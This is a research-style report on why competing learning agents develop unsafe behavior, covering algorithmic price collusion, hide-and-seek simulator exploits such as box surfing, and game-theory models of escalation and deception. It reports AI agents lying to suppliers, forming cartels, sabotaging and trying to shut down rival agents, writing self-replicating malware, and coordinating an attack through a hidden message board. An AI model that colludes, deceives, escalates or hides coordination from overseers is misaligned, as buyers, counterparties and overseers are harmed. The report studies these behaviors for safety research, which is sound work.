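# Unsafe behaviors that arise when learning agents compete

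## What it means for a behavior to arise only from competition

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put two pricing programs into a simulated market, where each set the price of its own product and learned from the resulting profit. The programs were not told to cooperate and could not send each other messages. They still learned to charge well above the competitive price, and their average profit was 70 to 90 percent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

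Researchers have found several unsafe behaviors in learning programs with rivals. Some programs charged high prices, while others deceived their opponents, escalated conflicts, or won by exploiting errors in their simulated world. Evidence is needed to show that competition caused any of these behaviors, because a program with no rival can also cheat, and a badly trained one can charge a high price by mistake.

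### Learning agents and the games they play

A learning agent is a program that changes how it acts in response to the results of its actions. Its policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each situation, usually a table or a trained neural network. In reinforcement learning, the designer supplies a reward, a number that scores what just happened, and training makes an action more likely when higher reward follows it. Calvano and colleagues used each firm's profit as the reward and designed their programs to maximize the expected value of Σ δᵗπₜ, where πₜ is the profit in period t and δ, the discount factor, sets the weight given to later profits (0.95 in the main experiments).

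The reward defines success but doesn't specify how to achieve it. In the hide-and-seek game in *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), the seekers scored +1 whenever they could see a hider and −1 otherwise. Both teams eventually learned to use the boxes and ramps in the arena, though the reward didn't directly encourage this.

An agent that learns alone usually faces a problem that doesn't change. Q-learning, the method used in the pricing experiment, keeps a running estimate of the long-run value of each action in each situation, and under certain conditions it is guaranteed to find the best policy for such a problem. Calvano and colleagues note that this guarantee no longer holds when a second agent is also learning, because each agent is adapting to a rival that keeps changing.

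Learning agents are often trained through self-play, in which an agent competes against current or past versions of itself and so always meets an opponent of about its own strength. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) recommends self-play for pricing programs because a firm may not know whether its competitors are people or software, and self-play tends to produce strategies that work well against many opponents. The program in that work settled on a rule that rewards cooperation and punishes a price cut for one period, which is roughly the rule a cartel would have written.

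"Competition" covers two kinds of game. In a zero-sum game, such as two-player poker, whatever one side gains the other loses. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests conflict only in part. For example, two shops want each other's customers, but both do better when prices are high. Two players in a zero-sum game have no joint gain to share, so they cannot collude with each other, and their conflict cannot leave both worse off. They can still bluff or exploit a bug.

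### Four behaviors and the people they harm

A winning bluff in poker is deception, but it harms nobody outside the game, and the players agreed to rules that allow it. Calling a behavior unsafe therefore requires an argument in each case, starting with who gets hurt.

Collusion has the clearest victim, which in a market is the buyer. The survey *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) describes collusion as generally secretive cooperation between parties at someone else's expense. It is explicit if the parties communicate and tacit if they do not.

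There is disagreement about what else counts as collusion. The usual benchmark is the Nash equilibrium of a single period, a set of prices from which no seller gains by changing only its own price. A price above that level is supracompetitive. Calvano and colleagues speak of collusion only when there is also enforcement, meaning that rivals respond to undercutting in a way that makes it unprofitable. Courts look for an agreement, so programs that overprice without ever communicating are generally within the law, as *Learning to Charge More* (2025) points out. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) applies the term to any supracompetitive outcome and cites the argument that the price harms consumers whatever policy produced it. That argument seems right about harm, since buyers overpay even when the only reason is that the sellers' software performs poorly. But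 the narrower meaning is the useful one for identifying the cause, because poor performance is not something a program learned from its rival.

Hammond and colleagues define deception as taking actions designed to mislead others. The word "designed" is awkward for a trained policy, since nobody designed the bluff and the policy may contain nothing like an intention. A workable reading is that an action is deceptive if it earns reward because someone else draws a false conclusion from it. The victim is whoever relied on the signal. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Shearer and others in which an agent trained to make trading profits learned to manipulate a financial benchmark, which misled the rest of the simulated market. Unlike poker players, real traders who use a benchmark have not agreed to a game in which bluffing is expected.

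Escalation is a series of hostile moves in which each side responds to the other with a stronger one. The same survey describes a study by Rivera and others in which language models controlled eight simulated nations. All five models escalated in some form, even when peaceful options were available. Escalation can harm both sides and anyone who lives under their decisions.

Exploitation of the environment differs from the other behaviors because the case for calling it unsafe is indirect. An agent exploits its environment when it earns reward through a strategy that works only because of an error or gap in the simulated world. The seekers in hide-and-seek, for example, learned to stand on a box and ride it across the arena, which the designers had not foreseen. This hurts nobody, but exploitation leaves designers with a policy that solves the wrong problem, and a similar search through a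 real computer network or marketplace might find real flaws. This argument is an extrapolation, and it is weaker than the one against high prices, where the harm in the simulation has an obvious counterpart outside it.

### Where these behaviors sit among multi-agent failures

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to act together. In one of their experiments, two language models, one trained on American driving rules and the other on Indian ones, had to clear the road together for an emergency vehicle. They failed in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40. The models weren't competing, so failures of this kind fall outside this report's subject.

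The survey defines conflict as any outcome of a mixed-motive game that could be better for someone without being worse for anyone else. Destructive escalation is a form of conflict. Collusion is cooperation where people wanted competition. Deception and exploitation of the environment don't have their own headings among the three failures. The survey treats deception as a product of unequal information, and it discusses hide-and-seek under selection pressures, the forces that determine which traits survive training and deployment.

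Several agents misbehaving at once does not show that competition caused the behavior. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, Cooperative AI Foundation, August 2026) describes how OpenAI agents used a hidden message board to coordinate an attack on the company Hugging Face. OpenAI believes that an important part of the cause was training agents to work as subordinates of a coordinating agent, which is training in cooperation.

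Hammond and colleagues also exclude any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system. This rule is sensible but harder to apply than it sounds.

### Three claims inside the word "only"

People who say that a behavior arises only from competition may be making one of three claims, each of which needs different evidence: that a lone agent cannot do it, that a lone agent could do it but does not learn to, or that it is rarer without rivals.

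Collusion requires more than one agent by definition, so its absence when an agent acts alone proves very little. Calvano and colleagues discuss an earlier study by Waltman and Kaymak (2008), in which Q-learning firms produced less than the one-period equilibrium quantity and so drove the price up. The effect was even larger when the firms had no memory and no concern for the future, although such firms cannot sustain a threat of retaliation. Calvano and colleagues suspect that the firms had failed to learn a good strategy. The presence of a rival therefore need not explain the high price in the way the word "collusion" suggests.

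The simulator's physics would let a lone agent surf, or ride a box, in an empty arena. Saying that box surfing arose only from competition means that agents found it only because opponents had locked away the ramps and left them no easier route. This would be an example of an autocurriculum, a sequence of new tasks that agents create for one another by adapting. Such a claim always depends on the lone agent's training time and reward, and a single lone agent that learned to surf would refute it.

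Lying in a negotiation does not require rivals, though it may be rarer without them. In Vending-Bench, a test run by the company Andon Labs, a language model manages a simulated vending-machine business. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Anthropic's model Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. A shop with no competitors has the same motive to haggle. Showing that rivals make such lies more common would require counting them with and without rivals. Andon Labs does give counts for price-fixing in its internal business simulations, where Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and the earlier Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. But those counts compare two models and don't measure the effect of having rivals.

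### Tests of whether competition is the cause

The most direct test is a single-agent control, in which the agent does the same or a comparable task without a rival. Vending-Bench nearly has one, with a solo version and an "Arena" version in which several models run machines at the same location. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel in the Arena. The solo version has no other seller to collude with, so comparing the two versions can't test whether cartels arise only from competition, though it could help test this for lies to suppliers or unpaid refunds.

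Whether a behavior requires competition is harder to test in hide-and-seek, because seekers have no reward to get without hiders. Baker and colleagues also trained agents without the contest, rewarding them instead for reaching unfamiliar situations, and compared how far agents and boxes moved with and without competition. The comparison supports the general point that competition led to richer use of objects. However, they did not count box surfing, so it remains open whether a lone agent would have found that exploit.

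Another test replaces the rival with a fixed script to see whether the behavior requires an opponent that adapts. If a program learns the same behavior against the script, mutual adaptation was unnecessary. The test gives a clear answer only if the program trains against the script. Researchers often introduce the script after training instead, which tests what the finished policy has retained.

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) rebuilt the market of Calvano and colleagues, trained 1,024 pairs of programs, switched the learning off and then changed the partners. On an index that is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price, programs scored 0.669 with their original partners and 0.134 with partners from other training runs. The high prices therefore depended mostly on the original pairing, which is good evidence that the two programs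 had produced them by adapting to each other. The result is not evidence that the threat of punishment kept prices high, and the programs still cut their prices when paired with a script that answered any cut with permanently low prices.

Researchers can also keep the rival and remove one of the learners' abilities. Calvano and colleagues made their programs short-sighted by lowering the discount factor. At a discount factor of 0.35, the profit gain fell from over 80 percent to 16 percent, and the coarse grid of allowed prices could explain about 12 of those 16 points. Programs without memory also earned little extra profit. So in this market, having a second learner was not enough to keep prices high.

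Finally, developers can remove the competitive part of training and see whether the behavior goes away. Anthropic did something similar with Claude. It traced its models' lies, threats and cartels in the Arena to training in business skills and training to resist hostile agents, and left both out of Opus 4.8. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model still fixed prices, though less often than its predecessors, and that the other misconduct was gone, so Anderson overstates the result when he says the behaviors disappeared. The result suggests that training was a cause, but it can't show that competition in particular was responsible, because Anthropic removed both kinds of training at once and the new model also differed from the old ones in other ways.

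### Learned against rivals, or shown on meeting one

Most of these tests assume that the agent learned its behavior by playing against someone. But a prompted model, meaning a language model that acts on instructions and recent history without further training on the task, may behave badly the first time it meets a rival. Anderson describes an example from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). Several Claude agents shared one codebase and had instructions to convert it to different programming languages. They tried to stop and shut down one another, and some escalated to self-replicating malware.

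The clash of goals triggered this behavior, but the disposition must have had an earlier source. Hammond and colleagues suggest that competitive training may favor aggression or deceit, especially when developers select agents for outperforming others. They also suggest that text written by people may pass on human vengefulness or the habit of treating every interaction as zero-sum. The prompt may also contribute. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) cites experiments in which seemingly innocuous changes in wording substantially altered how far language models colluded.

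To test whether a prompted model's behavior arises only from competition, researchers can keep the model fixed and vary the rival, the conflict of goals and the wording of the prompt. Testing a trained policy means retraining it under different conditions. The Claude models in the Arena need both tests, because they faced their rivals as prompted models but their behavior may also reflect their earlier training against hostile agents.

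## Why theory expects rivals to change what agents learn

An agent that trains alone can run out of things to learn. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a one-player version of the board game Go. The player puts black stones on a 19 by 19 grid and tries to surround as much territory as possible. Once the player finds the best solution, which is to line the edge of the board with stones, there is nothing more to learn. With a second player placing white stones, the game has occupied millions of people for thousands of years.

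### A task that changes with the rival

Leibo and colleagues use the word "challenge" for any change in how well an agent's current policy does compared with the alternatives. A rival creates a challenge when it switches to a strategy that calls for a different best response. When the agent adapts, it creates a challenge for the rival, which adapts in turn. This sequence of challenges is the autocurriculum, and it arises without anyone designing the tasks.

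A lone learner usually finds new strategies by trying actions that look worse than its current best one. An agent with an adapting rival can reach unfamiliar situations just by following its current policy, because the rival has changed what that policy leads to. Leibo and colleagues call this exploration by exploitation. It can free an agent from a local optimum, a strategy that beats every small variation on itself but is far from the best available. The locked ramps in hide-and-seek freed the seekers from a local optimum in this way.

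The argument covers only novelty, but it extends easily to unsafe behavior. A reward for beating a rival is the same whether the agent wins by a clever legal strategy or by exploiting a bug in the simulator, and a longer search should turn up more of both. Competition isn't the only way to keep a search going, though. Leibo and colleagues present autocurricula as a possible answer to the problem that researchers can't build varied environments by hand fast enough. A lone agent given many varied tasks might therefore search just as widely, and it would be a fairer single-agent control than one given a single easy task.

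### Cycles, stalls and missing opponents

The pressure to adapt doesn't always produce anything new. Suppose one agent mostly plays rock in rock-paper-scissors. Its rival learns to play paper, the agent learns scissors, and the rival learns rock. Each change forces the other agent to adapt, but soon both are relearning strategies they had before, without building on them.

Forgetting can cause the same problem in games that don't have this circular structure. An agent that trains only against its latest version may lose the ability to beat an earlier one, so an abandoned strategy starts to work again. An unsafe behavior may therefore appear in the middle of training, vanish and return later, so a test of the final policy alone could miss it. Developers usually deal with forgetting by training the agent against many varied past versions.

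Learning can also stall. In a game with few strategies, Leibo and colleagues expect competing agents to approach a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy. Go and chess have enough strategies to delay this for a very long time. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go through self-play, rediscovered standard sequences that human experts use and later dropped some of them for new variations.

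Finally, an agent trained by self-play faces only versions of itself. If none of them attacks a particular weakness, training doesn't correct it, and Go programs have kept serious weaknesses for this reason. So the theory suggests that rivals prolong the search for strategies, but they don't guarantee steady progress or a policy that is safe against unfamiliar opponents.

### When a high price can sustain itself

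The autocurriculum argument doesn't predict which strategies agents will find. For pricing, the theory of repeated games is more specific.

Suppose that two firms each earn 10 per period while both charge a high price. A firm that undercuts its rival earns 18 once. The rival then lowers its price for good, and each firm earns 4 per period from then on. Let d be each firm's discount factor. A firm that keeps its price high can expect

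10 + 10d + 10d² + … = 10/(1 − d),

while a firm that undercuts can expect

18 + 4d + 4d² + … = 18 + 4d/(1 − d).

Colluding is at least as profitable as undercutting if 10/(1 − d) is at least 18 + 4d/(1 − d). Multiplying both sides by (1 − d) gives 10 ≥ 18 − 14d, so d must be at least 8/14, or about 0.57. The 8 is the immediate gain from undercutting, and the 14 is the difference between the profit from undercutting and the profit under punishment.

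With d = 0.95, colluding is worth 200 and undercutting only 94. With d = 0.35, colluding is worth about 15.4 and undercutting about 20.2. Calvano and colleagues found large profit gains at the first discount factor and small ones at the second. Their market had different payoffs, but the gains changed in the direction this calculation predicts.

The rival must also be willing to carry out the threat. It would be here if 4 is the profit in the one-period Nash equilibrium, because once one firm has settled on the low price, the other can't do better than to match it. The economist James Friedman analyzed equilibria of this kind in his 1971 paper *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*.

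Punishment can be temporary if it lasts long enough to outweigh the gain from cheating. Each period of punishment lowers the cheater's payoff by 6 (10 minus 4), discounted by how far away it is. One period takes away at most 6, which is less than the gain of 8, so it can't deter cheating in this example. Two periods are enough if 6d + 6d² is at least 8, which requires d to be at least about 0.76. The one-period punishment that emerged from self-play in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* would therefore fail with these payoffs. It can work only where the gain from undercutting is smaller relative to the loss from punishment.

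### What the folk theorem leaves open

The folk theorem generalizes this example. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which, if the sellers are patient enough, any pair of prices that gives both at least their competitive profit can be an equilibrium of the repeated game. In the example, the firms could settle on profits of 10 each, 4 each, or 7 each if some pair of prices gives that.

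Tacit collusion is therefore possible but not inevitable, because charging the competitive price in every period is also an equilibrium, however patient the firms are. The theorem doesn't explain how a program that starts with arbitrary estimates would reach any of these outcomes.

Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, study that gap in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In this game each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect. Two Q-learning agents that remember only the previous round have three possible equilibria:

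- Both always defect.
- Both cooperate only after a round in which both cooperated.
- Both cooperate after any round in which they made the same choice, a rule known as win-stay, lose-shift.

The agents in this study never stop experimenting, so they don't settle permanently in any equilibrium. Meylahn and Schäfer instead predict how much of their time the agents spend cooperating, based on the difference between the estimated values of an agent's two actions. When the difference is small, a run of unusual results can easily reverse the ranking and end the cooperation. In simulations, this rule scored between 0.85 and 0.95, where 1 is perfect, at predicting whether cooperation or defection would dominate. The rule is still a heuristic. Meylahn and Schäfer proved that slow enough learners keep returning to every combination of strategies that are best replies to some opposing strategy, but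 they only conjecture that the shares of time settle down.

Learning against another learner isn't guaranteed to converge in general, so *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) relies on simulations with identical firms, constant costs and noise-free demand. Its pricing programs use soft actor-critic, a method that learns about neighboring prices together instead of one at a time. They could reach collusion within 50,000 periods, compared with about a million for Q-learning. Learned punishments made undercutting unprofitable in 36 percent of the deviations tested. So learners can find the equilibrium from the worked example, but in this market they often didn't.

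### High prices from correlated experiments

Several theories explain how prices can stay high without any punishment. To compare them, we keep the payoffs from the example and assume that a firm earns 1 when its rival undercuts it. A firm that knows undercutting would earn it 18 instead of 10 will undercut, at least if it ignores the future. In most of these theories, the program never learns that undercutting earns 18, or learns it and then forgets it.

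Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, consider firms that experiment with prices as if they had no competitors. Each firm uses an upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm. In period t, the algorithm gives every price a score,

average profit at that price + √(2 ln t / n),

where n is the number of times the firm has charged it. The algorithm then picks the price with the highest score, so it favors prices that have done well and prices that it has rarely tried.

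Their theorem assumes two firms with the same payoffs, two prices and demand without noise. Each firm earns more by charging the low price, whatever the other charges, but both earn more if both charge the high price than if both charge the low one. Each firm tries each price once in the first two periods. After that the firms have identical records, so the algorithm picks the same price for both in every later period. Whenever one firm tests the low price, so does the other, and both earn 4. If they started with opposite prices, each earned 18 from the low price once, but later results dilute it. The share of periods in which they charge the low price falls toward zero.

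The theory is fragile because it depends on the two firms' experiments staying in step, which noise can disrupt. In simulations with 91 prices, where the competitive price was 0.4 and the monopoly price 0.8, Hansen and colleagues found a typical price of 0.47 with the noisiest demand and 0.75 with the least noisy. Firms that experimented at random stayed close to the competitive price throughout. However, a little randomness may not be enough to bring prices down. *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) reports that high prices can persist when a UCB algorithm breaks ties at random.

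### High prices from coupled learning

*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) shows that independent random experiments don't always solve the problem. In the paper's game, two players each have $2 and can put it in a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. With g = 1.8, each player ends up with $3.60 if both invest and $2 if neither does. If only one invests, the investor gets $1.80 and the other player $3.80. Each player therefore ends up with more by keeping the money, whatever the other does.

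The players use Q-learning with no memory of past rounds, so they can't retaliate. They still cooperate in cycles:

1. While both invest, occasional experiments show that keeping the money pays slightly more, and one player switches.
2. The other player's investments now do badly, so it soon switches too.
3. Both earn only 2, and their estimates for keeping the money drop quickly.
4. They rarely test investing during this phase, so their estimates for it stay near the value it had when both invested. Both go back to it.

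Banchio and Mantegazza prove that this effect has a threshold in a continuous-time approximation of the learning process, assuming that both players start with the same estimates. Let ε be the probability that a player picks its action at random. If ε is at least 1 − √((2 − g)/g), the players always end up keeping their money. Below that threshold, some starting estimates lead the players to end up investing at least half the time. For g = 1.8, the threshold is about 0.67, whereas researchers typically set ε to 0.1 or less. Assuming identical starting estimates makes the proof tractable, but the cycles also appear in simulations without this assumption.

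A further theorem extends the result to any prisoner's dilemma, for some range of learning rates, when both players use the same kind of learner and start with the same estimates. The result arises because an agent learns quickly about the action it is taking and slowly about the others. Banchio and Mantegazza also prove that an agent that updates its estimates of all actions at the same rate will learn the dominant strategy, if there is one and its opponents keep trying every action. In games without a dominant strategy, if all players learn this way and seldom experiment, they end up with actions that survive the repeated removal of every option that is worse than another whatever the rivals do. A pricing program can update all its estimates at the same rate by calculating, after each period, what every other price would have earned against the rival's actual price.

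### Sellers that ignore their rivals

Recent studies differ on how often programs that leave rivals out of their demand model end up with high prices. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) models firms that first vary their prices independently, then estimate demand as if they were monopolists and charge the price that looks best. In this second stage, the firms' prices become correlated, which pushes them above the competitive level.

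*Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) studies sellers that keep experimenting with their prices. It assumes that demand is linear with independent noise, and that a seller's own price affects its sales more than all its rivals' prices combined. An "oblivious" seller fits a straight line to its own past prices and sales, uses the line to calculate the best price, and adds a random variation that is independent of the other sellers' variations.

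If the variation fades slowly enough, each seller's average price converges to a limit that depends on chance and can take any of a continuum of values. If the variation stays the same size and is strong enough relative to the error from ignoring rivals, the prices around which sellers vary converge to the Nash equilibrium. This strength condition is only sufficient, and in simulations prices approached the competitive level even when the condition failed by about two orders of magnitude.

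These results are compatible, since Baek and colleagues' firms stop experimenting. Wu and Zeevi found that near-monopoly prices appeared when sellers reduced their experiments on the same schedule and disappeared when the schedules differed. They conclude that the high prices are better understood as failures to learn than as collusion. In their model, a seller that tracks its rivals earns more than one that doesn't, so ignoring rivals isn't a stable way to keep prices high. That weakens the theory as an account of what well-informed firms would choose, though it may still describe firms that use simple software without thinking about competitors.

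### Commitment without threats

The explanations so far all rely on sellers who fail to see a profitable price cut. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues argue that high prices can persist even when neither seller makes this mistake or uses an explicit threat.

The theorem assumes two sellers, a fixed total demand and a market in which the lower price wins all the customers. Each seller can observe the probabilities with which the other chooses its prices. One seller, the learner, uses a no-regret algorithm, which over time earns on average at least as much as the best fixed price would have earned against the same rival prices. The other seller, the optimizer, can use any strategy that earns at least as much as picking prices uniformly at random. Then the average price stays above a constant fraction of the monopoly price, even though the competitive price is close to zero. A similar theorem covers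 markets where customers are sensitive to price but don't all buy from the cheaper seller.

Suppose, for example, that the monopoly price is 1 and the optimizer draws a price uniformly at random between 0 and 1 in every period. If the learner charges p, it wins with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average. This is highest at p = 1/2, so the learner settles near that price. Customers pay the lower of the two prices, which is 3/8 on average. The optimizer can do better than the uniform distribution. When it chooses the best fixed distribution, the average price is about 0.74 in numerical calculations, though the proof guarantees only a much smaller constant.

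The optimizer never reacts to anything, so it can't threaten the learner. If the optimizer began to undercut persistently, the learner would lower its price in response, which one could call a deterrent. This differs from the punishment in the worked example because the learner is only seeking its own best price, not giving up profit to discipline a rival.

The result depends on the sellers using different kinds of strategy. If both use certain common no-regret algorithms, the theorem implies competitive prices. The same is true if both meet a stricter standard called no swap regret, under which a seller also couldn't have gained by replacing every use of one price with another. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) discusses a proposal to define competitive behavior by this standard. An advantage of this definition is that it can be applied to a single seller. The commitment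 result shows that one seller's good behavior doesn't guarantee a competitive market. It also makes collusion harder to define. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* cites an argument by Hartline that some high prices result from one seller's non-competitive behavior and aren't collusion.

### Escalation and deception in two small games

Escalation can follow from the same kind of incentive as a price war. The table below lists invented payoffs, with A's first and B's second.

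| | B holds back | B escalates |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| **A escalates** | 8, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 8 by escalating and 6 by holding back. If B escalates, A gets 2 by escalating and 1 by holding back. A should therefore escalate in either case, and so should B. They end up with 2 each when they could have had 6 each.

Wu and Zeevi describe an economic version of this. Among sellers that ignore their rivals, the one that varies its prices most estimates its own demand most accurately. Each seller therefore has a reason to experiment more than the others, and constant experiments are so costly that all the sellers' profits fall below the competitive level. But the escalation also moves prices toward the competitive level, which is good for buyers.

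Some conflicts have different payoffs. If mutual escalation gave each side 0 instead of 2, the best reply to an aggressive opponent would be to back down. Repetition also changes the result. With the payoffs in the table and permanent retaliation, neither side gains by escalating first if d is at least 1/3. The ability to retaliate can therefore prevent escalation, just as it can keep prices high, so training that removes it to prevent collusion might make conflicts worse.

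Modeling deception requires a different payoff table because one side must rely on what the other reports. The table lists the sender's payoff first. Honesty slightly lowers that payoff because an honest sender has to check the facts.

| | Receiver relies on the report | Receiver ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| **Sender is honest** | 6, 6 | 1, 2 |
| **Sender lies** | 8, 0 | 2, 2 |

Lying is better for the sender whatever the receiver does. The receiver's best reply to a liar is to ignore the report, so both get 2 instead of 6. In this equilibrium nobody is fooled, but both do worse because useful information is lost.

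A lie keeps working only if the receiver is slow to adapt or still has a reason to trust the sender. Relying on the report gives the receiver a payoff of 6 if it is honest and 0 if it is a lie, while ignoring it always gives 2. Relying on reports is therefore no worse than ignoring them as long as at least a third are honest, so a sender that mixes in enough true reports can go on deceiving. A third party can be even worse off. For instance, people whose contracts depend on a manipulated financial benchmark can't ignore it.

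### How experiments can tell the theories apart

A high price is consistent with all the pricing theories, so researchers can't use the price alone to choose between them. The theories differ on what should happen when a researcher forces one program to undercut its rivals, and on which changes should lower prices.

| Explanation | After a forced price cut | What should lower prices |
|---|---|---|
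| Punishment | The rival responds strongly enough to make the cut unprofitable | Making the programs short-sighted or removing their memory |
| Correlated experiments | The cut pays, and the rival doesn't react to the price itself | Noisy demand or independent random experiments |
| Coupled learning | The cut pays at first, and the rival may follow as its estimates change | More exploration, or updating every price after every period |
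| Oblivious sellers that stop experimenting | Some change of price pays, and the rival notices only its own sales | Continued experiments, or tracking rivals' prices |
| Commitment | The optimizer doesn't react, and the learner follows only if the cuts continue | Having both sellers use the same suitable no-regret algorithm |

*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) defines collusion by enforcement, as Calvano and colleagues do. The central test is therefore whether programs punish a rival that is forced to cut its price. The result is harder to interpret while the programs are still learning, because they adapt to each other and can follow a cut in a way that resembles punishment. Switching learning off first removes that confusion, since a fixed policy can respond only if it has memory. Some doubt about the cause of a response remains, because work by Abada and Lambin, cited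 by Meylahn and Schäfer, suggests that apparent punishment schemes may be a by-product of programs that gradually stop exploring.

The other theories can be tested too. If an autocurriculum drives the discovery of exploits, stopping the rival from learning should slow that discovery, and a lone agent with equally varied tasks should find fewer exploits. Escalation should become less common when agents can remember an attack and care about later rewards. Lies should become less effective as receivers learn, unless the sender tells the truth often enough to keep their trust.

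## Experiments in simulated physical worlds

Hide-and-seek is a well-documented case of an autocurriculum that led agents to exploit their simulator. Baker and colleagues recorded each change of strategy and the conditions under which the later strategies failed to appear. Their results therefore give some evidence of what competition contributed, but the experiment lacked the control needed to settle the question.

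### The rules of the game

The arena ran in MuJoCo, a program that simulates the physics of moving bodies. Each game had one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine boxes, two ramps and a random layout of walls and rooms. An agent could move, grab an object just in front of it, and lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object could unlock it. Agents could see anything unobstructed in a 135-degree cone in front of them, and their range sensors measured distances in every direction.

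Each game lasted 240 time steps. The seekers couldn't move during the first 96, which gave the hiders time to prepare, and no agent earned a reward in that period. After that, every hider scored +1 at each step if all the hiders were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite score. An agent that strayed too far outside an 18-meter square received −10.

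Baker and colleagues trained all the agents through self-play with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning that limits how much each update can change the policy. The agents shared one policy network, but each acted only on its own observations. The researchers ran the main experiment three times from different random starting points.

### Six stages in 458 million games

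At first the hiders ran away and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build forts by pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them. After another 75 million games, the seekers learned to push a ramp up to the fort, climb it and jump in. About 10 million games later, the hiders were using part of the preparation phase to drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there.

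These timings are approximate. Baker and colleagues also report that their default model took 132.3 million games, or 34 hours of training, to reach this ramp defense.

The researchers expected the ramp defense to be the last stage, since it seemed to take away the seekers' only tool. But after about 380 million games, the seekers began to ride boxes from the locked ramps to the forts. The hiders eventually responded by locking every box before they built their fort. Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* puts this last stage at 458 million games. Baker told Inverse that the games took less than five days, with around 4,000 running in parallel.

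The final defense was incomplete, and the hiders' average reward kept falling after they discovered it, probably because one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock all the boxes. Teams of two locked 25 percent more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36 percent more. The hiders could make surfing harder, but the simulator still had the flaw that allowed it.

### Why box surfing works

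The boxes were too high to climb without a ramp, so a seeker had to carry out several steps in order:

1. It dragged an unlocked box next to a locked ramp.
2. It climbed the ramp and moved onto the box.
3. It grabbed the box underneath it, which bound the two together.
4. It pushed itself toward the fort, and the box moved with it.

In the simulator, the movement action applied a force directly to the agent's body, whether or not the agent was touching the ground. Nothing received an opposite push, so an agent standing on a box and holding it could carry it along. A person standing on a real crate can't move it across the floor by pushing with their feet, because their feet push the crate backward as hard as the crate pushes them forward, and the two forces cancel out.

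Each rule involved looks harmless by itself. A designer checking the movement action would probably picture an agent on the floor, where a force with no physical source looks like ordinary walking. The flaw was there from the first game, but seekers had little reason to surf while the ramps could still be moved, because pushing a ramp to the fort was easier.

### Other exploits in the same arena

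The paper mentions several other exploits only briefly, including hiders that ran out of the arena while shielding themselves with boxes. The technology site Packt Hub lists the examples from OpenAI's announcement. Before there was a penalty for leaving the play area, hiders in rare cases took a box and ran with it endlessly. Hiders also learned to remove the ramps from the arena. According to Inverse, they did this by pushing the ramps through the outer walls at certain angles. Seekers learned to launch themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

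OpenAI writes in its post that agents "quite often" exploit an environment or its physics engine in unintended ways, but it doesn't give counts or report when in training each exploit appeared. The hiders' removal of ramps depended on having opponents, since the ramps were a threat only because seekers used them. It is less clear whether the launching trick did, because it might have been useful to any agent that needed to get over a wall.

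One of the biggest surprises came in a variant of the game where three hiders had to protect 50 pieces of food from two seekers. Baker and colleagues hoped the hiders would build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders used the preparation phase to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes. This worked extremely well, and the hiders did it within the rules and without exploiting faulty physics. A lone agent couldn't have learned this strategy, because it consists of disabling an opponent.

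### Competition was not enough

Whether agents reached the later stages depended heavily on the scale of training. Each update of the networks used a batch of experience, by default 64,000 short stretches of play. Halving the batch size made little difference to the number of games agents needed to reach the ramp defense, but with batches of 16,000 or 8,000, they never reached it in the number of games allowed. The agents also needed a second network, used only in training, that estimated future rewards from a full view of the arena. When this network received only what the agent could see, agents trained on the same computing budget never got beyond using ramps.

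Baker and colleagues also made the arena less varied, with the batch size held constant.

| Agents per team | Boxes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | None | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | None | 2 |
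| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Fixed | None | 2 |

Every version had a hider competing against a seeker, but box surfing appeared only in the three versions with walls. Without walls, lone hiders usually ran away and carried boxes as movable shields, possibly because a wall can serve as one side of a fort, so a hider without walls needs more boxes and time to build one. If the hiders never build a secure fort, the seekers have no use for ramps, and the later behaviors in the sequence don't develop.

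The table also shows that surfing appeared under three different settings, so it is unlikely to have been a fluke. Surfing appeared again when each agent had its own policy network, though training then took more games.

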